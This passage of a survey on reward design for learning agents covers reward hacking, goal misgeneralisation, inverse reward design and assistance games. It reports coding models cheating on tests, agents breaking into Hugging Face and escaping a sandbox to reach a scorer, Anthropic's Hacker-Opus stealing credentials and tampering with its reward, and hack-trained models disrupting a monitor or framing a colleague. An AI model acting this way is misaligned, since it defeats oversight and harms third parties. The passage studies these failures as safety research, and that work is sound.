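The argument covers only a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent that keeps asking what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proposes such an agent as one remedy and limiting capability as the other. In a result it calls Goldilocks' Law, the paper proves that however little information the designer conveys, some reward and some degree of optimisation do better than an uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The courier example fits this result, since a KL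 penalty with $\alpha$ = 10 improved on the courier and one with $\alpha$ = 2 did harm. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable degree of optimisation exists, so the designer still has to find it.

### Language model agents that go after the test

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models that write software. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is both an outcome and a proxy for working software.

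Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave current models hard programming problems in a setting where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw database behind that history, then the file system for a newer copy of the software or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and they differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Gui thinks models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but the attempts alone don't establish it. Some of them may not count as cheating, since human programmers routinely consult a project's history. Looking up an existing repair might satisfy a requirement to fix the fault by any honest means, but not a test of whether the model could work out a repair itself.

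More capable models don't always hack their rewards more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to software tools exploited flaws in their tasks. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks without an exploit, while the older GPT-4o solved 79.5% and had an exploit rate of 0.9%. These models differ in training as well as ability, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Some models that hacked, including OpenAI's o1, tried to change a task's constraints, especially in its harder versions.

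The consequences can reach beyond the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. (Whether hacking learned on one task spreads to other behaviour is a matter for the next section.)

To detect hacking, researchers need a second measure that the agent isn't trained on. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four small language models on 1,461 programming problems, rewards them according to an evaluator with known loopholes, and uses a strict evaluator only to audit the results. A solution that passes the flawed evaluator but fails the strict one has earned its reward without solving the problem.

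Outside such experiments there may be no agreed strict evaluator, and the choice of evaluator can change how capable a model appears. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's *time horizon*. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026 METR reported that one model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The horizon is longer if runs that passed by cheating count as successes than if they count as failures.

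## Whether the trained agent pursues the reward it was given

An agent can earn a high return throughout training, then competently pursue something other than its reward when conditions change. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent still scores well on its reward. It can happen even when the reward has no fault, in which case the designer can't fix it by correcting the reward.

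The reward, the agent's behaviour and any goal inside the agent are distinct. The designer chooses the reward, and training uses it to adjust the policy. An observer can learn what the trained policy tends to bring about by watching it in different environments. The agent may also represent a goal internally, for example as a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be, but an observer cannot identify that goal from the reward or from a few runs.

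*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by behaviour alone. It occurs when a model could carry out the intended task in new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning, but acts consistently with some other goal. A robot that gets stuck in a hedge is merely incompetent, so it doesn't count. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also considers the agent's internal goals, and explains why the distinction from incompetence matters. If an agent plans with a biased estimate of reward, understanding its environment better may only make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

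### Different aims, same reward

Suppose the garden's owner has settled on *c* = 8 and the designer has added a penalty of 8 for trampling, so the written reward is correct. In every training garden, a flower bed lies across the 4-step route and a clear route of 10 steps goes around it. The long route returns 10 and the short one 8, so the robot learns to go round. It has never come across a bed that didn't call for the longer path. At least three aims fit what it has learned:

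| What the robot in effect aims at | Training gardens | No flower bed | Bed on the long route | Bed on the short route, long route of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest return | 10 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Never touching flowers, then speed | 10 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Taking the longer path | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |

All three earn 10 in training, so more training in the same gardens can't separate them. Which one the robot learns depends on what is easiest for its network and learning algorithm to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to pick up aims that rely on simpler features than the reward does, or that provide more frequent feedback.

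A robot that always takes the longer path earns 2 in a garden where it could have earned 16. A designer can notice this by continuing to record the return under the written reward function after training.

### Coins, spheres and shields

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. In their best-known experiment, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. It starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still hit the coin a little more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

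Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy. An agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any reward information there, generalised correctly to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. They trained a different agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

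Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed, in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, a bot sometimes showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own reward and so had the information it needed to stop.

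In another of their examples, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but protected it from monsters. Some agents were trained in runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer runs, these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, while agents trained in runs of 100 steps didn't.

Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns. Each example included questions to the user about the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still responded, "What's 6?"

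It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from the reward or from how the agent generalised. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have learned "be informative" from harmless questions and applied it to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such advice. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also note that they designed many of their examples to misgeneralise, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

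### Training on the cases that separate the aims

Varying the training gardens may not be enough if the variations are rare. If 1% of the training gardens have the bed on the longer route, the best policy averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 16 = 10.06, and the robot that always takes the longer route averages 9.92. Training that stops within 0.14 of the best possible return could produce either policy.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training on *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best return available in a given level:

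$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\theta) - J(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, or garden, and $J(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected return there. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The robot that takes the longer path has regret 0 in ordinary gardens and 14 in the rare ones, so the adversary would show it the rare ones until the robot changed its behaviour.

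Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for each kind of training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose ordinary training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If the levels that separate the two aims make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of the training set, the result can still be a policy that entirely pursues the wrong aim in new conditions. But a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels. (This version assumes that the agent can see which level it is in.)

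The experiments tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests. Ordinary training failed until the separating levels made up about 10% of levels in the corner and chest mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The most flexible method, when given the exact best return for each level, worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

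A real designer rarely knows the best possible return. When the same method estimated that value from the best return the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest maze. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in the separating levels, so the method underestimated how much the agent could improve there.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. An owner who has thought only about ordinary gardens may not have decided on a penalty for unusual ones. Regret-based training gives the designer better control over whether the agent pursues the written reward, but this helps only if that reward is good.

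### Whether agents seek reward itself

Suppose the robot's reward comes from a sensor at the door that records each delivery. Then "make the sensor record a delivery" is another aim that earns full reward in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore treats tampering with the reward as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers disagree about how likely agents are to learn this aim.

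*When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, a question on a discussion forum, names Alex Turner and Gwern as the two main opponents in this debate. Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not optimise reward. Gwern, a writer, replied that with many algorithms they do. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If a delivery robot rewarded through a sensor were such an agent, it would rather trip the sensor with an empty tray than deliver a parcel while the sensor is broken.

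Turner points out that the common *policy-gradient* algorithms make a network more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. The network need not detect or represent the reward. A robot's early successes come from recognising doors and avoiding walls, so training strengthens those computations. It can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot never has any.

The usual objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as arriving at the door. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue food, love and other things that used to accompany it. Turner adds that a capable agent that already cared about deliveries would avoid changing itself to care about sensors, because fewer parcels would then arrive.

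The agent that followed the wrong bot fits this account, since it ignored a falling reward that it could observe. Anthropic's *Reward Tampering* describes a controlled study of whether models progress from mild cheating to worse behaviour. Models that had practised milder cheating rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This low rate supports Turner's account, but the study also shows that tampering can arise.

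Gwern first argues that a planning algorithm optimises reward if it searches possible actions for the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this when the search uses an explicit reward criterion. Policy-gradient training could also produce a network that has learned to do such a search internally. The simplicity of the training algorithm would then not show whether the network optimises reward.

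Turner's premise about early training is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about the grader from the start. Turner has since conceded this and now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

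The strongest evidence for reward seeking so far comes from Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. At Anthropic, they trained a large model on 80 of the company's production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader would approve. Its written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

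Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would have earned reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to real incidents, and one of their simulations imitates the attack on Hugging Face.

Hacker-Opus is strong evidence against the idea that training won't produce reward seekers, but the researchers chose environments that rewarded cheating. A model that wants to pass every test would also behave much like one that wants reward for its own sake. The two sides may partly be describing different agents. The sphere-visiting agent had one type of task and a bot that was nearly always worth following, while Hacker-Opus had a wide range of tasks that all had a grader it could fool. Variety in training discourages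 aims that only sometimes coincide with the reward. If the reward is faulty, the same variety may favour the aim of satisfying the grader.

### Planning with a learned estimate

Both sides need a distinction that Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work if it resembled the brain, draws in *Reward Function Design* between the real reward and the agent's estimate of it. An agent considering a plan can't look up the reward, because the plan hasn't happened yet, so it relies on a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward. The real reward arrives only after the agent acts, and then corrects the estimate for next time.

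Suppose the robot has trampled only red tulips in training, and its value function has learned to assign lower values to crossing red beds. Faced with white roses, it predicts a return of 16 for the short route, crosses the bed and receives 8. The penalty then corrects the estimate, but the robot has already trampled the bed. If the robot instead considers a plan to unplug the sensor that detects trampling, and its value function assigns that plan a high value, no later penalty will correct the mistake, because the sensor will be unplugged.

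The value function can also lead an agent to avoid reward. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count it as bad, even though taking it would trigger the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. This looks admirable from the person's point of view, but a designer who had relied on the reward to steer an agent would see it as a loss of control.

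Byrnes also points out that training the value function longer brings back the risk of reward hacking, while stopping early leaves the agent with whatever rough aims it has learned by then.

His account fits planning agents better than it fits many current agents. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, and it used its value function only during training. Langosco and colleagues found that this function gave high values to the wall at the end of the level, and that the coin had no noticeable effect on them. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. Its policy favoured simply moving right, even when that meant leaving the position its value function rated highest.

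### Hacking that spreads

Training on a reward can also change how a policy behaves outside the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks became misaligned in unrelated situations. They first told the models about some hacks, either in the instructions or through extra training documents. One hack makes a program exit with a success code before the tests can check it. They then trained the models on tasks from Anthropic's production environments in which the hacks worked. The models that learned to hack also misbehaved in separate tests, some of which gave them the chance to disrupt a system that monitored them or to frame a colleague.

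In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them, but the model was rewarded for passing the tests by any means. All four models learned to hack. In the version with about 70,000 training documents and no hints, two of the four learned to hack.

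The wider misalignment was uneven. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of one set of general questions. Golechha and colleagues used a stricter judge than Anthropic and dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, and their models had only three easily memorised hacks to learn. Any of these differences could explain why their result was weaker. Misalignment does spread in some models, but nobody can yet predict how much.

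### What the instructions teach

Anthropic's study also found that when the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but became much less misaligned elsewhere. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it when fine-tuning models on examples of bad behaviour. To stop a model from learning to cheat on tests, they changed the training prompts to ask for code that works only on the given test cases. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training gave better protection.

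The likely explanation is that the instructions change what the rewarded behaviour means. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. Its instructions are to keep off the flowers, but the written reward omits them, so training rewards the short route across them. The model may learn that flowers don't matter, or that it should ignore instructions whenever disobeying them earns a higher score. The second lesson applies to every task, not only to those in gardens. If the instructions allow any route, the robot earns the same reward for the same path without disobeying them.

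For such a model, the designer has to choose the reward and the instructions together. If the tests are an imperfect check, "make these tests pass" describes what is rewarded more accurately than "solve the problem properly", but it can also encourage hacking. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions on one small model. It learned to hack under all of them, soonest when the instructions asked it to. They saw no clear benefit from inoculation, and in two tests misalignment rates were highest with inoculation prompts.

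Inoculation can also leave a model that still behaves badly in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under several other instructions, including a benign one. These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that reusing the training phrase, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back.

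*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation earlier, before the fine-tuning that teaches the bad behaviour. After training on risky advice, one inoculated model gave misaligned answers to similar questions at a rate of 0.21, against 0.49 without inoculation. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on those questions and about equally well on less similar ones. A designer who uses it has to keep the permission out of the instructions the model receives after training, which is difficult when users write their own.

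## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

A designer who sets no penalty for trampling flowers may think the flowers are worthless, or may only have tested the robot in gardens without flowers. An agent that takes the written reward literally behaves the same way in both cases. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent infer the intended objective, using as evidence the written reward and the environments the designer wrote it for. *Inverse reward design* is the problem of making this inference.

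People interpret speech similarly. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". A missing penalty is informative in the same way, but only if a designer who cared about the flowers would have had a reason to include one.

### Working back from the written reward

The method starts from a model of the designer, who has an intended objective $R$, looks at a training environment $M$ and chooses a written reward $\tilde{R}$ from a set of options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose written rewards that produce good behaviour in $M$, as judged by $R$:

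$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R, M) = \frac{e^{\beta J_R(\tilde{R},\, M)}}{\sum_{R'} e^{\beta J_R(R',\, M)}}$$

Here $J_R(\tilde{R}, M)$ is the expected return, under the intended objective, of an agent that optimises $\tilde{R}$ in $M$. The sum covers every reward $R'$ the designer could have written, and $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. The designer picks a reward at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always picks the one with the best results when $\beta$ is large.

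Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each intended objective:

$$P(R \mid \tilde{R}, M) \propto P(\tilde{R} \mid R, M)\,P(R)$$

where $P(R)$ is the agent's *prior*, its belief before seeing the written reward. Only behaviour in training enters the calculation. If two written rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, the agent draws the same conclusions from either.

The sum in the first formula, called the *normaliser*, corrects for objectives that make every behaviour score highly. Without it, at $\beta = 0.1$, the hypothesis that a delivery is worth 40 instead of 20 would get $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight, although the value of a delivery has no bearing on which trampling penalty the designer would write.

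The normaliser is hard to compute because each term requires working out how an agent would behave under a different reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards and adds up their terms. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over the paths the robot could take. This amounts to pretending that the robot watched an expert demonstrate the robot's own training behaviour $\beta$ times, and inferring a reward from those demonstrations, which is known as *inverse reinforcement learning*.

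### The same penalty from two gardens

Suppose the flower bed is worth either 0 or 30 to the owner, with equal probability, and the designer can write a penalty of either 0 or 30. The designer has written 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

If the training garden had no flower beds, the robot took the short route there and earned a true return of 16, whatever penalty the designer wrote and whatever the flowers are worth. The designer was equally likely to write either penalty, so the probability that *c* = 30 stays at one half. When the robot later meets a bed on the short route, that route is worth 16 − 15 = 1 on average, so the robot takes the long route, which is worth 10.

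If the training garden did have a bed on the short route, the robot crossed it with a penalty of 0 and would have gone around it with a penalty of 30.

| Value of the flowers | True return with a penalty of 0 | True return with a penalty of 30 | Probability that the designer writes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 16 | 10 | 0.65 |
| c = 30 | −14 | 10 | 0.08 |

A designer who valued the flowers at 30 would probably have seen the robot trample them and added the penalty. The probability that *c* = 30 therefore falls to 0.083/(0.083 + 0.646), or about 0.11. The short route is now worth about 12.6, so the robot crosses the bed.

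The written reward is the same in both gardens, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from knowing where the designer tested it. For the designer who tested only in a paved courtyard, using this knowledge works better than training with the written reward alone.

### Avoiding lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not considered.

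In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for each type of ground, including lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains unsure what the weight should be, and a cautious planner avoids lava. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test maps one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that takes its reward literally may head for the lava. A robot using inverse reward design goes to the target that both sensors identify.

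The two harder versions have no lava indicator. The robot receives 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depends on the type of ground. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the 50-number readings or trains a classifier to recognise the three types. With the fitted reward, inverse reward design kept the robot out of the lava almost as well as in the simple versions. All methods did worse with the classifier, partly because it could mistake lava for the target.

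These results show that the inference can detect a gap in the designer's experience even when the robot has no label for what is missing. But lava was the only unfamiliar ground in the test maps, so a robot that avoided anything new would have done just as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would also avoid something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold.

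### The price of planning for the worst

The Lavaland robot samples a set of possible objectives and picks the path with the highest worst-case return across them. It doesn't maximise its average return over the objectives, because that would be the same as optimising their average and would ignore the uncertainty.

In the garden, a worst-case planner compares −14 for the short route with 10 for the long one and takes the long route. It does so even when the probability that *c* = 30 has fallen to 0.11, and so loses an average of 2.6 per delivery. If the flowers are worthless, it loses 6 on every delivery. More evidence doesn't change its choice unless it rules out *c* = 30 completely.

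The worst case also depends on where each possible objective has its zero. Adding a constant to an objective never changes which route scores higher under it, but it can change which route looks best in the worst case. Suppose the robot measures every return relative to crossing the bed. Crossing then scores 0 for both values of *c*, while going round scores −6 if *c* is 0 and 24 if *c* is 30. The worst case is now −6 for going round and 0 for crossing, so the robot crosses the bed.

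Of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the robot's behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. In the garden, it depends on how the robot was trained. If the robot trained without flower beds, its training behaviour is worth 16 for both values of *c*. Relative to that, crossing a bed scores 0 or −30 and going round scores −6, so the robot goes round. If the robot trained by crossing a bed, crossing becomes the reference and the robot keeps crossing.

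Lavaland's planner also works better when it takes the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. This is more pessimistic, because a different objective can apply at every step. However, each dangerous type of ground needs only one sampled objective that penalises it, even if no single objective penalises them all.

### Limiting regret instead

An older approach avoids the problem of the zero point by comparing each policy with the best alternative. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards that fit what the designer has said so far. (Such a set can also represent incomplete preferences, but here the designer has a definite reward that the agent doesn't know.) They choose the policy with the smallest possible loss in the worst case, called the *minimax regret* policy:

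$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\left[J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the regret of policy $\pi$ if the reward is $R$, compared with an alternative $\pi'$. Any constant in $R$ cancels out. For the garden with *c* anywhere from 0 to 30, only the two extremes matter:

| Policy | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 30 | Regret if c = 0 | Regret if c = 30 | Largest regret |
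|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 16 | −14 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Long route | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Short route one time in five | 11.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The mixture minimizes the maximum regret, because taking the short route more or less often would raise the regret at one of the extremes. This is an odd recommendation for a flower bed, since following it means trampling the flowers one day in five to hedge against uncertainty about a penalty the owner could simply state. If the owner allows only one fixed route, the long one has the lower maximum regret.

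The two rules can also disagree about fixed routes. Suppose the owner is sure that *c* is at most 8. The worst-case planner still takes the long route, because 10 is more than the short route's worst case of 16 − 8 = 8. But the short route can do at most 2 worse than the long one, while the long route can do 6 worse than the short one, so minimax regret favours the short route. This seems the more sensible choice unless the owner has a special reason to fear the worst case.

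Regan and Boutilier treat computing the policy as a game against an adversary. In the garden, the algorithm might begin with only *c* = 0 and choose the short route. The adversary replies with *c* = 30, where that route has a regret of 24. The algorithm adds this case and finds the one-in-five mixture. No value of *c* gives the mixture a regret above 4.8, so the search ends. In larger problems the adversary's task is the slow part, but an approximation that Regan and Boutilier tested had an average error well under 10%.

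### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Both rules so far apply when the agent plans. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead builds caution into how the agent scores its actions as it learns. The agent keeps several separate estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from several annotators. It then scores the action as

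$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(a\,\sigma_m + b\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ measures how much the estimates disagree, $\sigma_h$ measures how much the annotators disagree, and $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the discount. On a 10×10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 runs. The agent with discounting visited them 274 times, which is 93.6% fewer.

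The experiment makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. Singha simulated the annotators and made one much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the places to avoid. The agent averaged a reward of only 1.23, while a direct trip to the goal would have earned about 8, so it probably seldom reached the goal. On a smaller grid, its true return was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return on that grid, but the returns in the results, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

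The formula also has a flaw when values are negative. A certain loss of 10 scores −10, but an equally bad action with enough disagreement to make the denominator 10 scores −1, so the agent prefers the action it knows less about. Singha proves that more uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. If all the annotators overlook the flowers, they will agree, and the agent won't discount anything.

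### Asking only what matters

A cautious agent loses value because it has to act before it knows what the designer wants. It can often find out with little effort. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is this reward at least *b*?", which the designer can answer with yes or no, without giving an exact value. In the garden, the robot could ask whether a trampled bed is worth at least 15. If the owner says yes, the long route is best for every remaining value of *c* and the robot can stop asking. If the owner says no, *c* is between 0 and 15 and the minimax regret falls from 4.8 to 3.6.

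In a large problem, most rewards make no difference to the best policy. Regan and Boutilier's method therefore asks about uncertain rewards in states that the current policy, or the adversary's alternative, often visits. In small random environments with 50 unknown rewards, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. About 68% of the original uncertainty remained at that point, measured by the total width of the ranges of possible reward values. In a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, it reduced regret almost to zero within 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

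This suggests that designers may not need to specify everything. But the answers came from a simulated user who was always right. Real owners may not know whether a flower bed is worth 15 steps, and a single wrong answer permanently rules out the correct value.

### One environment at a time

Designers who prefer to write rewards can also divide the work. A single reward for all environments is hard to tune because a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They treat each reward as evidence about the same intended objective and multiply the likelihoods. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution over objectives.

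Ratner and colleagues tested designing a separate reward for each environment with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders. Separate design took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Some of that gain could have come from the inference alone, so they also applied inference to the single rewards, and separate design still did better.

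Further studies found that the advantage depends on the environments. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of ground, and it largely disappeared when each contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Ratner and colleagues also found that when few rewards produce the right behaviour in an environment, designing one takes longer but provides more information about the intended objective. At the opposite extreme, every trampling penalty works in the garden without flower beds, so the robot learns nothing about *c* there.

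The participants saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, as in Rani and colleagues' comparison of goals and rewards, so the results apply mainly to tasks where the required behaviour is already known.

### Choosing the question and the garden

A designer's final reward reveals which behaviour they liked best but little about how they would rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who tunes a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She dislikes overnight flights but never added a penalty for them, because the agent never chose one during training. The agent later books her a cheap overnight flight.

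Mindermann and colleagues have the agent offer Alice a small set of rewards and ask which is best. They choose the sets so that she sometimes has to compare options she wouldn't normally consider. In one pair, both rewards ignore stopovers, but one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the reward that gives the $8 flight, and the agent infers that she minds flying overnight. With ten possible rewards, learning only which is best distinguishes ten cases, whereas comparing pairs could eventually distinguish about 3.6 million orderings.

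The agent selects each question by its expected *information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the intended objective. This is calculated by taking the unpredictability of the answer and subtracting the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the objective. The subtraction is needed because the designer might be answering at random, which would make the answer unpredictable but not useful.

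In tests with simulated designers, asking the designer to choose from small random sets of rewards led to lower regret than the original form of inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Well-chosen sets lowered regret further. In another type of question, the designer adjusts the weights of a few features while the rest stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that people will answer more accurately when they choose from a small set, but they didn't test this on people.

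An agent can also choose which environments to show the designer. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, start from *iterative reward design*, the cycle of trial and error described earlier. Their system searches for informative environments during development so that the designer does not first encounter them after release. In the garden example, a plot without flowers would yield no information about *c*. A plot with a flower bed on the short route would yield about 0.27 bits on average, out of the 1 bit needed to determine whether *c* is 0 or 30.

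He and Dragan tested their system for proposing environments on a simulated car merging into another lane. They compared its proposals with random environments and with ones that looked difficult because other cars and obstacles were close. The proposed environments led to better rewards from simulated designers. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, they also led to the fewest violations of basic driving rules. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward still led to a crash. In others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rules, so a test that only counted violations would have missed the problem.

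A designer who discovers a new consideration can add it to the reward, and the system then reinterprets all the earlier rewards. An old reward with no trampling penalty is no longer evidence about flowers if it was written for a garden that had none. But the system can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, and if no simulated garden has flowers, the designer won't see the problem until the robot is at work.

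### Working out the goal together

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant learns about the goal from what the person does, including how they react to its actions. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and again in 2016, the second time as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

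In such a game, the robot needs no separate reward for asking questions. Suppose it can wait one step at the gate while the owner tells it whether *c* is 0 or 30, which are again equally likely. Without asking, its best option is to go round, for a return of 10. If it asks, it can take the better route in each case, for an average return of (16 + 10)/2 − 1 = 12 after subtracting 1 for the wait. A robot that maximises the shared reward will therefore ask.

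Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games have an advantage over training on people's ratings. Raters can mistakenly approve of unhelpful actions, which gives an assistant an incentive to mislead them. In an assistance game, the return depends on what the person wants, so their approval has no value in itself.

The difficulty is computational, because the assistant has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have. Earlier work mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game based on Minecraft in which the assistant helps to build one of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses without seeing the plan. The assistant earns 1 for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early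 attempts were wrong.

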